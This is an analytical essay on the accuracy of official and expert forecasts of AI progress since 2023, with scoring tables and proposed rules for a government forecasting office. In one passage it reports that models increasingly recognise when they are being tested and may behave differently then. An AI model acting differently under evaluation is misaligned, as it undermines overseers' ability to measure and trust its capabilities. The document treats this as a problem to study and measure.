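These bodies mostly published judgements in words, and the Commission added a conditional projection about China. Where they gave a time horizon, it ranged from ten years to nearly thirty. None forecast a quantity, so their errors can't be expressed as percentages. They were too pessimistic about programs that learn from data, and JASON was several years too optimistic about self-driving cars. None seems to have gone back to check its forecasts, although Lighthill gave a favourable opinion of his own.

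## Official AI assessments since 2023

The panels of 1966 to 2021 each reported once, but governments have assessed AI almost continuously since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Some of their officials' statements about the future can already be checked. The British government began in October 2023 with three papers for an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the governments at the summit then commissioned a regular international report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises on economic policy, has written scenarios for 2030, and the United Nations has set up a scientific panel.

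### Who writes them and who has to agree

UK government officials wrote the three papers and asked outsiders for advice. Eight experts commented on the main paper, *Frontier AI*, without having to endorse it. "Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. More than 50 experts contributed to *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Officials also drew on intelligence assessments for *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*.

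Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the international report. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 writes the text, specialists and companies comment on drafts, and an advisory panel gives technical feedback, which the writers can reject. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of the panel. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is not among the 29.

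Unlike the IPCC, Bengio's team does not need governments to approve its text, so it can publish quickly. It released full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. But no government has committed itself to the findings, so any of them can ignore the report without contradicting itself.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, mostly publishes its own measurements. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is based on two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems. The institute's staff describe the pace of development as "extraordinary".

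These bodies share people and sources, so agreement among them is weak evidence, as it was when two American panels relied on the same researchers in 2016 and 2017. Bengio commented on the British paper of 2023, chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel, which released a preliminary report in July 2026 (summarised in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The AI Security Institute helps run the international report's secretariat. The international report includes the OECD's scenarios, and British officials cite both the report and the OECD's scenarios in their own.

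### A trend that sped up

Many of the forward-looking statements in the international report project the level something will reach if its measured growth rate continues. The most useful one to check is about the length of software tasks.

METR, the evaluator that assessed Anthropic's progress in 2026, collected 170 research and programming tasks and recorded how long skilled people need for each. Some take minutes and others days. It then gave the tasks to AI systems and estimated the task length at which each system succeeds half the time, and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In 2019 the best systems could do tasks that take people a few seconds. In 2025 they could do tasks of 2.5 hours at a 50% success rate, or 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. The length had doubled about every seven months. Bengio and colleagues wrote that if this continued, systems could complete tasks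 of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives METR's figures for the length of task AI could complete at a 50% success rate as 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, roughly one every three months. At one doubling every seven months, the length in February 2026 would have been about 40 minutes.

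March 2024 may be a flattering starting point, but the figure in the international report leads to a similar conclusion. Even if METR had measured the 2.5 hours in January 2025, the earliest month consistent with the report, doubling every seven months would have given about 9 hours by February 2026, short of 12. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic also points to a similar conclusion, estimating that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

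Bengio and colleagues projected the length of tasks that AI systems could complete with 80% success. In 2025, the task length at 50% success was about five times the length at 80%. If that ratio still held in February 2026, when the projection was published, the best systems could already complete tasks of roughly 2.4 hours at 80% success, close to the "several hours" expected by 2027.

The seven-month figure was a fair average over six years, but averaging over that period hid a recent acceleration in software tasks and caused the error. A forecaster has to decide how much of the past to use. For solar power, extending a fast early growth rate for many years gave figures that were too high. The Government Office for Science repeated the seven-month rate in the evidence annex of the same document that records the jump from 4 minutes to 12 hours, without commenting on the difference.

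The measure has limitations. Bengio and colleagues point out that an 80% success rate is too low for unsupervised professional work, and that METR's tasks leave out many of the difficulties of real projects, such as missing information and the need to coordinate with colleagues. Few of the 170 tasks take a person more than a day, so the estimates become less precise as systems improve.

The report also covers trends in computing power and algorithms. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which would multiply it about 3,000 times by 2030. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year, with three as the central estimate. The report says that at the upper end of that range, models could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. This seems to be a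 mistake, because a sixfold reduction each year for four years comes to about 1,300 times. The report's figure fits a rate of two to three times a year, the lower half of the range, so a regulator who relied on it to set a computing threshold would expect the threshold to last much longer than it might.

### Five futures and four

The British Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 and consulted over 70 experts. It identified five uncertainties, including how capable and how safe AI would become, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. Officials removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered the most diverse and informative. They did not vote on likelihood, so a scenario's selection is not evidence that it will happen.

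The scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024) all leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can test policies against them. This goes further than the American energy agency's assumption that laws will not change. The report itself calls it implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030.

In June 2026 officials replaced the set. The new scenarios follow three paths for AI capability, and they can be set beside the four that the OECD wrote for the international report:

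| Progress by 2030 | OECD | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but needs a lot of help | No equivalent |
| Slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct its own errors | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks, and does days of software work |
| Continues | Does many professional tasks that take a month, with high-level direction | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks |
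| Accelerates | Matches or beats people at cognitive work | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The OECD illustrates each path with an older technology. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, the discovery of antibiotics slowed after a golden age, computer chips improved steadily for five decades, and DNA sequencing became cheaper at an accelerating rate.

Neither body gives probabilities. The OECD's range runs from roughly the AI of 2025 to systems that match or beat people at cognitive work, so the outcome can hardly fall below it. The British range starts higher, because officials assumed that even on the slowest path AI in 2030 would be substantially more capable than the systems of 2026. The outcome would fall below that range only if progress nearly halted. Because both ranges are so wide, checking whether they contain the outcome is a weak test of accuracy.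 A better test is whether AI has already passed the bottom of a range.

That has already happened to the first British set. In its lowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", capabilities improved more slowly than many expected. In 2026 officials renamed the scenario "Slow Burn" and wrote that AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively. They also rewrote "AI Wild West", a scenario in which many groups own moderately capable systems. In January 2024 its capability score was 3 out of 5. Two and a half years later, its successor scored 1 and represented a slowdown, though the two scores are not strictly comparable because officials also changed the story.

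The new set of scenarios is also becoming outdated. On its slowest path, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself. Within six months, AI systems had proved several famous conjectures in mathematics. Officials had expected AI to far outperform experts in mathematics on the middle path, but not on the slowest. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, though, and the slowest path may still describe most other work in 2030.

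The OECD's "continues" path also looks likely to arrive early, at least for software. If task length doubles every seven months, which is a slow rate, the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time would reach a month of human work in late 2030. The tasks it completes 50% of the time, which were 12 hours long in February 2026, would reach a month in spring 2028 at the same rate.

### Forecasts with odds attached

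The British paper on risks to 2025 is the best material for a scorer. Officials used the same kind of yardstick as UKHSA, in which "unlikely" means 25–35% and "highly likely" means 80–90%. Five of its statements had a clear enough event:

| Event | Chance given, October 2023 | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of AI development slows | 25–35% | No |
| Open models overtake the leading commercial ones | 10–20% | No, they were about three months behind |
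| AI fully automates computer hacking | 25–35% | No |
| Developers release larger and better language models | 95–100% | Yes |
| Governments lack full insight into companies' progress | 80–90% | Yes |

The Brier score is 0.045 if each probability band is scored at its midpoint, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Someone who was certain that nothing surprising would happen would have scored a perfect 0, so the result is weak evidence of skill. If the stated odds were exactly right, the chance of all five events going the expected way was about one in three.

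The hacking forecast came closer to being wrong than the table suggests. In 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work automatically. The paper's deadline is also unclear, since officials wrote "by 2025" in some places and "over the next 18 months" in others. The forecast holds under either date, but it would have been harder to score with a deadline a year later.

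Other statements in the paper fail the rules set out earlier. The paper says synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, a claim that cannot be checked. It also calls the emergence of unanticipated threats "almost certain", which in practice nobody could refute.

The forecasts in the companion papers were also accurate, mostly because they were general. Officials expected the cost of developing a leading model to rise from tens of millions of pounds to hundreds of millions or more. By the time of the 2026 international report, training one cost about $500 million. Officials also thought rapid progress would probably continue for several years, and it has. Some of their experts correctly expected models to "solve more complex mathematics", but that forecast was too vague to distinguish better homework help from proofs of century-old conjectures.

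The British experts' dates for general AI ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some experts said it would never arrive. Officials published this range, which was an improvement on 2016, when American officials reduced similarly varied opinions to "at least decades", although a range that includes "never" is of little use for planning.

### How long each edition stayed current

| Document | Evidence up to | Published | Overtaken by |
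|---|---|---|---|
| British papers | September 2023 | October 2023 | AI agents that no longer got stuck in loops on simple tasks, by 2025 |
| First British scenarios | Late 2023 | April 2025 | A rewritten set, June 2026 |
| International report, first edition | Early December 2024 | January 2025 | OpenAI's o3 model, before publication |
| International report, second edition | November 2025 | February 2026 | Longer software tasks, the same month |
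| New British scenarios | May 2026 | June 2026 | Proofs in mathematics, autumn 2026 |

The timing of the first international edition was the unluckiest. Two weeks after its evidence cutoff, OpenAI announced o3, which works through long chains of reasoning before it answers, and Bengio had to add a note about it. o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%.

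The foreword to the October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that AI is "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". A November update covers safeguards and risk management. Despite these updates, the 2026 edition gives a FrontierMath score of about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5, although the record had passed 40% by the end of December 2025. In an interview with Transformer for the launch, *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

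The assessments' descriptions of what AI can do went out of date within months. Their lists of risks have lasted much better, as have their explanations of why AI might improve, such as the effect of more computing power.

### How outside forecasters did

A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, partly tests whether anyone could have forecast this. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast where several measures would stand a year later, and Epoch AI helped to analyse the results. The starting scores below are those after o3.

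| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slightly too low |
| Fixing software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
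| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | More than three times too high |

On the four tests scored in per cent, the forecasters missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 30, so their skill score was about 0.67. That is a good result for a group recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter. The group was also unusual in that half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and most of those with experience in AI had worked in it for five years or less.

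The respondents did worse on consequences. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, but many had assumed it would grow two to three times. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

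Longer-range forecasts were much too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, so their Brier scores on the question were 0.95 and 0.84. People remember this question because of how it turned out, so judging the whole tournament by it would be harsh.

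The Institute also supplied forecasts for the 2026 international report. Its experts gave even odds that AI would reach 55% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the hardest level, which consists of research problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It can presumably solve the easier problems too, so AI probably reached the 75% forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

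The Institute had also asked how likely AI progress was to accelerate enough to fit the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20% and superforecasters at 8%, and the question is still open. The scenarios don't include probabilities like these.

### Why the official writers avoid probabilities

Bengio and colleagues say their task is to summarize existing evidence for policymakers, who then decide what to do. They write that researchers cannot reliably predict when a particular capability will appear, and that experts disagree about whether growth in computing power will continue. The writing group included Sayash Kapoor, who expects slow-moving institutions to limit AI's effects, and Tom Davidson, who has argued that AI could rapidly speed up its own development. Any single numerical forecast would have been a compromise between members with very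 different views of the future.

Officials at the Government Office for Science go further, treating the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty that they say no calculation of probabilities can resolve. They put the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of their work. The British papers of 2023 give more specific reasons for distrusting numerical forecasts, which often draw on a narrow pool of experts, overestimate or underestimate progress, and leave out laws, public attitudes and what several AI systems might do together.

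The record of outside forecasters partly supports this caution, but when officials decline to give odds, their readers have to guess them. Bengio and colleagues call planning for several scenarios "essential", and a government cannot prepare equally for AI progress stalling and for AI that outperforms its whole civil service. It has to decide how much to spend on each, which depends on how likely each is. Anyone who reads "by 2027" in a trend statement and puts it in a plan is already using the statement as a forecast, but one without a margin of error.

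Officials can put probabilities on AI events. British officials did so in October 2023, in the same set of papers that called quantitative forecasting a limited tool. Wide disagreement among experts is not a good reason to withhold estimates, because a body can publish the spread, as the British did for general AI. The 2026 international report took a step in this direction by including the Forecasting Research Institute's numbers, though it did not adopt them as its own.

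### What the companies disclose

The 2023 papers warn that people inside AI companies may know more than anyone else about what the next models will do and when. Officials see models late and often see little of the data, computing power or internal tests behind them. The 2026 report's statement that GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate. The Government Office for Science relied on an Anthropic press release when it wrote that AI had crossed a critical threshold for misuse in 2025.

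A company can also change the measure that a forecast depends on. The AI Digest survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk of AI persuading people, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, so the question has no answer. Many respondents expected companies not to disclose high scores in hacking tests, and Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the survey's cybersecurity forecasts were too low.

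The AI Security Institute depends less on such disclosures because it runs its own tests, but the results are getting harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. The Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. If models behave differently when tested, a trend based on test results could be wrong even if every measurement is accurate.

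The British paper on risks gave probabilities for events up to about two years ahead. The international report mostly extended measured trends to 2027 or 2030, and the OECD and the Government Office for Science wrote scenarios for 2030 without probabilities. The British probabilities had a Brier score of 0.045 on five fairly easy questions. The trend for software tasks was too slow. It had a doubling time of seven months, but the doubling time over the following period was closer to three. Official trends and most outside forecasts of capability underestimated progress, though the outside forecasters overestimated public concern. Bengio and colleagues wrote that events since the 2025 edition of the international report had been largely consistent with its rapid trajectories, and British officials compared their old and new scenarios in an annex, but neither group scored its earlier statements.

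## What the cases share, and how to build an official AI forecast that can be checked

The table compares the cases on the same five facts. Bodies with very different records have separate rows.

| Body | Type of statement | Time span | Size of error | Direction | Checked itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Conditional projections, judgements in words | 1–18 years | Fuel economy at least 43% too high on average | Expected people to build or buy too soon | No |
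| EIA | Conditional projections | Up to 25 years | About 4% (nuclear) to 50% (coal) | Too high for demand and coal, too low for gas, wind and solar | Yes, but without an overall score since 2026 |
| IEA, solar power | Scenarios | 7–14 years | 85–92% | Too low | Mostly left to outsiders |
| IAEA, nuclear power | Forecast | 26 years | Nearly 13 times | Too high | Yes, but only for estimates since 1981 |
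| NISTEP, Japan | Median year for each topic | Up to 30 years | About 30% of topics not realised, dates wrong by up to decades | Varied by field | Yes, but not the dates |
| Preparedness ratings | Implied forecast | None stated | Correlation with deaths anywhere from 0.5 the wrong way to 0.5 the right way | Rich, well-connected countries rated too high | Yes for the index, mostly outsiders for WHO's |
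| PCAST, swine flu | Scenario | Months | Deaths at least 2.4 times | Too high | No |
| CDC, Ebola | Conditional projection | Up to 4 months | 28 times (Liberia), 19% (Sierra Leone) | Too high, too low | Yes, within four months |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub | Forecasts with probabilities | Mostly 1–4 weeks | 39% less error than "no change" for deaths | Too low in rising waves, too high in falling ones | Yes, continuously |
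| IPCC, temperature | Conditional projections | 35 years so far | 1990 projection about 40%, close to nothing with actual forcing | No consistent direction | Yes, in 2013 and 2021 |
| AI panels, 1966–2021 | Judgements in words | 10 to nearly 30 years | No quantities to measure | Too pessimistic about learning, too optimistic about cars | No |
| AI assessments since 2023 | Trends, scenarios, a few probabilities | 2–7 years | Task length doubled about every 3 months, not 7 | Too slow | No scores |

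### Where the errors came from

Some of the errors were predictable because a rule produced them. The EIA's reference case let tax credits expire on schedule, but Congress kept renewing them. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, argues that when a projection's policy assumption does not hold, the gap between projection and outcome is not a forecast error in the usual sense. That defense is weaker when the same assumption fails repeatedly. He also notes that such models commonly omit government responses to the trends they project, even though those responses change the trends. An agency could keep its reference case and also forecast whatever that case holds fixed, for example by estimating a 70% chance that Congress will renew the credit. None of the bodies in the table did this.

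Growth was harder to forecast. The IEA projected that solar installations would stay flat while they were rising by about a quarter a year. Extending the growth rate would have improved that forecast, but not the forecasts for nuclear power. The international AI safety report did extend a trend for software tasks, but it used a six-year average, and actual progress overtook its forecast within months. In each case, the forecasters had to judge whether growth would stall, continue or speed up, and they gave no probabilities for the outcomes they rejected.

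Scoring forecasts doesn't show which questions the forecasters didn't ask. None of the 832 topics that Japan's panels wrote for the survey published in 2010 mentioned AI, and the Global Health Security Index gave little credit for closing borders. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) describes the same problem in long-range forecasts of American energy use. Actual use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the range of dozens of forecasts made in the 1970s. Most of the forecasters had not allowed for how much energy the economy could save after the oil embargoes. A scenario by Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency, was one of the few exceptions.

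Other bodies measured the wrong thing. The preparedness ratings counted laboratories and plans, although the important outcome was deaths, and NISTEP's realisation rate ignores the dates its experts were asked to forecast. AI forecasts could make the same mistake by relying on test scores. The best models of 2026 get nearly full marks on very hard mathematics tests, but on every task they fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

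Forecasters also like to explain their errors by saying that people acted on the forecast and changed the outcome. Craig and colleagues even count a forecast that fails this way as a success. The cases give this explanation only limited support. It accounts for only about half of CDC's error for Liberia by the end of October 2014, and very little of PCAST's error for swine flu. The American limits on chip exports, which followed a warning about China's progress in AI, are a more convincing example.

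Vague forecasts have no measurable error, which is probably part of their appeal. JASON wrote that deep learning "may" matter only modestly for general AI, a claim too vague to be proved wrong. Agencies made much larger errors when they held assumptions fixed or misjudged growth, but they could learn from those errors.

### Why there is no average accuracy

The bodies had no shared bias towards optimism or pessimism. They overestimated nuclear reactors, energy demand and epidemics, and underestimated solar panels and AI. They tended to be slow to recognise products that factories or programmers could copy cheaply, and too hopeful about large projects that took years to build. JASON's confidence in self-driving cars doesn't fit this pattern, and neither do the forecasts that expert systems would stay narrow, which were almost all correct.

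The number of doublings a forecast had to cover is a better guide to the size of its error than the length of its horizon. The IPCC's temperature projection was about 40% too high after 35 years, while CDC's Ebola projection for Liberia was 28 times too high after four months. Ebola cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days, so the four-month projection covered six to eight doublings. World solar capacity doubled between five and six times from 2010 to 2024, whereas global temperature did not grow by repeated doubling.

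Bodies that checked their own forecasts were not always more accurate. The EIA has audited its outlook for decades and kept projecting too much coal. The Hub was quicker to act on its scores, but it had an easier job because it knew the answer within weeks, while NISTEP waits about 20 years.

Averaging the errors would therefore be misleading. Seven of the errors in the table are 43% for fuel economy, 49% for coal power, 92% for solar, 1,170% for nuclear, 140% for swine flu deaths, 2,700% for Ebola in Liberia and 40% for warming. Their mean is about 605%. Without Liberia it is about 256%, and the median of all seven is 92%. None of these figures measures the accuracy of any official body. The sample also leaves out every assessment that made no checkable statement, and includes some cases because they were famous.

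Scores in a common unit would not fully solve the problem, because some questions are harder than others. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, compare this to weather forecasting, where a good score is much easier to get in Phoenix than in St. Louis because the weather in St. Louis varies more. They say nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to standardise difficulty.

### Assumptions matter more than methods

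The political scientist William Ascher did a similar audit in *Forecasting* (1978), covering fifty years of American expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. His main conclusion was that a forecast's accuracy depends mostly on its core assumptions, the forecaster's basic picture of the world in which the trend will develop. The method only works out what follows from those assumptions, so a more sophisticated model will not correct a wrong picture. Ascher also found that forecasters often kept an assumption after new data had contradicted it, which he called "assumption drag".

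For *Forecasting with Econometric Methods*, Armstrong (1978) surveyed 21 experts in econometrics, the statistical modelling of economies. Of the experts, 95% agreed that econometric methods gave better short-term forecasts than other methods, and 72% agreed that complex econometric methods did better than simple ones. He then reviewed 41 published studies and found little support for either belief.

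Ascher's conclusion fits many of the later cases. The EIA's 2007 outlook assumed that the economy would grow by almost 3% a year, the IPCC's 1990 projection assumed too much greenhouse gas, and the IAEA's 1974 forecast assumed that electricity demand would keep doubling every decade. The IEA's flat projections for solar power and Japan's forecasts of a cancer drug, which stayed about 15 years away for three decades, are good examples of assumption drag.

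But accurate assumptions alone do not make a forecast accurate. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) compared forecasts of German economic growth with the assumptions behind them. More than 75% of the squared errors were associated with errors in the assumptions. However, setting all the assumption errors to zero would have reduced the typical error only from 1.52 to 1.13 percentage points, or by about a quarter. Methods mattered in the epidemic forecasts too. Combining many models made the Hub's forecasts of deaths more accurate than any single model, and Ebola models that allowed growth to slow had errors about 90% lower. Slowing growth could be called an assumption rather than a method, and the two are often hard to separate.

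An office that forecasts AI should therefore spend much of its effort on a few assumptions: how fast companies will add computing power, whether better test scores lead to better work, and how much AI speeds up research on AI.

### What numerical probabilities make possible

The best evidence that officials can give useful probabilities comes from Canadian intelligence. Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises the Canadian government. He had his analysts tie each probability word to a number. "Very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%, as his co-author David Mandel recounts in Policy Options. The reports sent to ministers contained only the words, but the division kept the numbers.

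*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made between 2005 and 2011. The mean Brier score was 0.074. Forecasting the average frequency for every event would have scored 0.240, so the analysts' skill score was about 0.69. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Senior analysts were somewhat better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not.

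The analysts were underconfident, in that events they called likely happened more often than they said. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%, for example. The correction reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They fitted it to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones, and they warn other agencies not to copy it. It also turned 90% into complete certainty, so a single such forecast that proved wrong would receive the largest possible penalty. Without numerical probabilities, nobody could have discovered the underconfidence.

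The study also found that vague wording made many forecasts hard to score. Of 2,315 unconditional forecasts, 16% used words such as "could" or "might" that were too imprecise to be given a numerical probability. About 20% of the rest had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. Mandel and Barnes tested whether leaving these out had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. Counting the ambiguous outcomes as partial ones raised the Brier score only to 0.090, and counting the "could" and "might" forecasts as 50% gave 0.097.

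Barnes was scoring a division he had managed, although two outside experts judged the outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers raise the more serious objection that many questions seem to have been easy, since 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year and more than half earned nearly perfect scores. The experts also rated each question's difficulty after they knew the answer. The follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration and no sign that easy topics were the main reason, but only 2,013 of its 3,622 forecasts could be scored.

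In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts of world events from a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies and rounded them to the categories that analysts normally use, such as seven bands of probability words. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the detail in the numbers was useful even though it came from judgement rather than a formula. This is evidence against intelligence agencies' frequent objection that numbers would give a false impression of rigour.

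Probabilities expressed in words can also mislead readers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) finds that Canadian intelligence forecasts lose much of their accuracy when readers decide for themselves what the words mean. It also reports that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts.

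### A procedure for an AI forecasting office

If a government set up a small office to forecast what AI will be able to do and how people will use it, seven rules would help the office avoid most of the errors described above, though each rule has drawbacks.

The office should forecast things that somebody will measure anyway. The market researchers of 1983 forecast billions of dollars in AI sales without agreeing on what counted as AI, so nobody can now say whether they were right. Good targets include the share of firms that use AI, metered electricity use, and results on a set of test tasks that the office keeps secret and unchanged. The office should not rely on test results alone, because the preparedness ratings showed that a plausible measure can be a poor guide to the outcome people care about. This approach would leave out some of the most important questions, such as whether a model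 would deceive its users, because they have no agreed measure. To reduce the risk of forecasting only what is easy to count, the office should publish the questions it rejected, with its reasons, and ask outsiders to propose others each year. In 2009, for example, an outsider might have asked Japan's panels why they had no topics on AI.

Forecast horizons should be short. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every three months, so two doublings take only six months. At the older rate of seven months, they take just over a year. CDC's Ebola model was accurate two weeks ahead but badly wrong after six doublings. Ministers need to plan power stations and schools for 2040, so the office can still publish long-range forecasts, but it should attach nearer milestones to them, as the White House did for general AI in 2016, and check those on a fixed date. Ascher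 cautions that good short-term forecasts do not prove that a model will work over the long term, because the pattern may change later.

Every forecast should give its probability as a number. Officials could use the probability bands of the British intelligence yardstick, but Friedman and colleagues' result suggests that numbers would be better. This mainly takes training and some courage. A minister who hears "30%" may treat it as "no" and blame the office if the event happens, and some officials will prefer a word that can't be held against them. The British papers of 2023 show that officials can do it.

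The office should publish a baseline forecast beside each of its own, which takes almost no extra work. The EIA's central case did worse than "no change" for 10 of 18 quantities, but nobody could see this until outside researchers calculated it. Because the office could choose a weak baseline to make itself look good, it should fix the rule for choosing baselines before it makes any forecasts, and publish more than one baseline if it can't decide.

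AI systems could now supply a second baseline. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, a team of the ten best AI programs trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap has shrunk to 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own test. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says they are now close.

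There are reasons to be careful with such a baseline. Some test questions come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on events, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster on the Institute's test had reliably beaten the price it was given. This suggests that part of the programs' skill may come from the market, and many official questions about AI have no market. It doesn't show that people forecast better than the programs, because the superforecasters didn't reliably beat the price either. The programs' results also come mostly from questions settled within months. The companies that make the models have an interest in forecasts of their own progress, and the office's staff will probably consult the same models, so the two forecasts may not be independent. Using models from several companies and saving their answers on the day of the forecast would help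 with the companies' conflict of interest, but it wouldn't make the two forecasts independent.

Someone outside the office should decide whether each forecast came true, under a rule published with the forecast. NISTEP let expert panels judge topics in their own fields, and they judged generously. The rule should name a data source, since two respected agencies differ by 132 GW on how much renewable power the world added in 2025. Outside judges cost money and can disagree, as Mandel and Barnes's two experts did on about five of the 50 forecasts they both judged. A harder problem is that AI companies own much of the evidence and can withhold it. The office can ask mostly questions with public answers, and it should publicly cancel any that prove impossible to settle. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a useful model. The group, which monitors American democracy,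 published probabilities from experts, the public and AI programs side by side, and records which questions have been settled or annulled.

The office should also score each forecast a second time, after rerunning its model with the actual inputs in place of the assumed ones. *Improving Prediction of Energy Futures*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that a 1990 projection of American energy use in 2000 was within 1.4% of actual use but overestimated electricity and petroleum prices by about 25%. Lower prices should have led people to use more energy than projected, so the projection was probably right by luck. To make these reruns possible, the office has to publish its assumptions and keep old models in working order, which takes staff time every year. It should always publish the second score with the raw one, so that wrong inputs can't be used to excuse a bad forecast.

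Finally, the office should publish its forecast errors every year in the same format. Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that forecasters rarely look back at their own work, and that even those who do sometimes change what they report. The EIA dropped its table of average errors in 2026, and the IAEA's review began after its worst forecasts. A fixed format can preserve a bad measure, such as the 487.5% error for oil imports, so the office should be free to add columns but not remove any.

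Publishing misses also gives politicians who want to close the office an argument for doing so. But Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment without anyone tallying its errors, so keeping quiet about them did not protect it. Tetlock and Mellers describe a subtler risk, that after a public failure an agency may simply become more or less willing to raise the alarm, depending on its last mistake. They add that the Brier score penalizes a missed disaster and a false alarm equally, but the public does not. A long record makes it easier to resist overreacting to the last mistake, because the office can show how many false alarms it would have to accept to catch one more real event.

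### Five forecasts and their scores

Suppose, in an invented example with invented outcomes, that the office publishes five forecasts on 1 January 2027. The trend baseline assumes that last year's change will repeat and assigns an 80% probability to the resulting outcome. The AI baseline is the median answer of several AI systems.

| Forecast | Who settles it | Office | Trend | AI | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
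| A public model completes half of the 60-hour software tasks in a fixed set by 30 June | Standards institute | 90% | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| At least 30% of firms use AI every week in September | Statistics agency | 60% | 80% | 50% | No |
| Data centres use at least 15% more electricity in July–September than a year earlier | Grid operator's meters | 80% | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| At least one company reports a serious AI incident by 31 December | Regulator | 30% | 20% | 20% | Yes |
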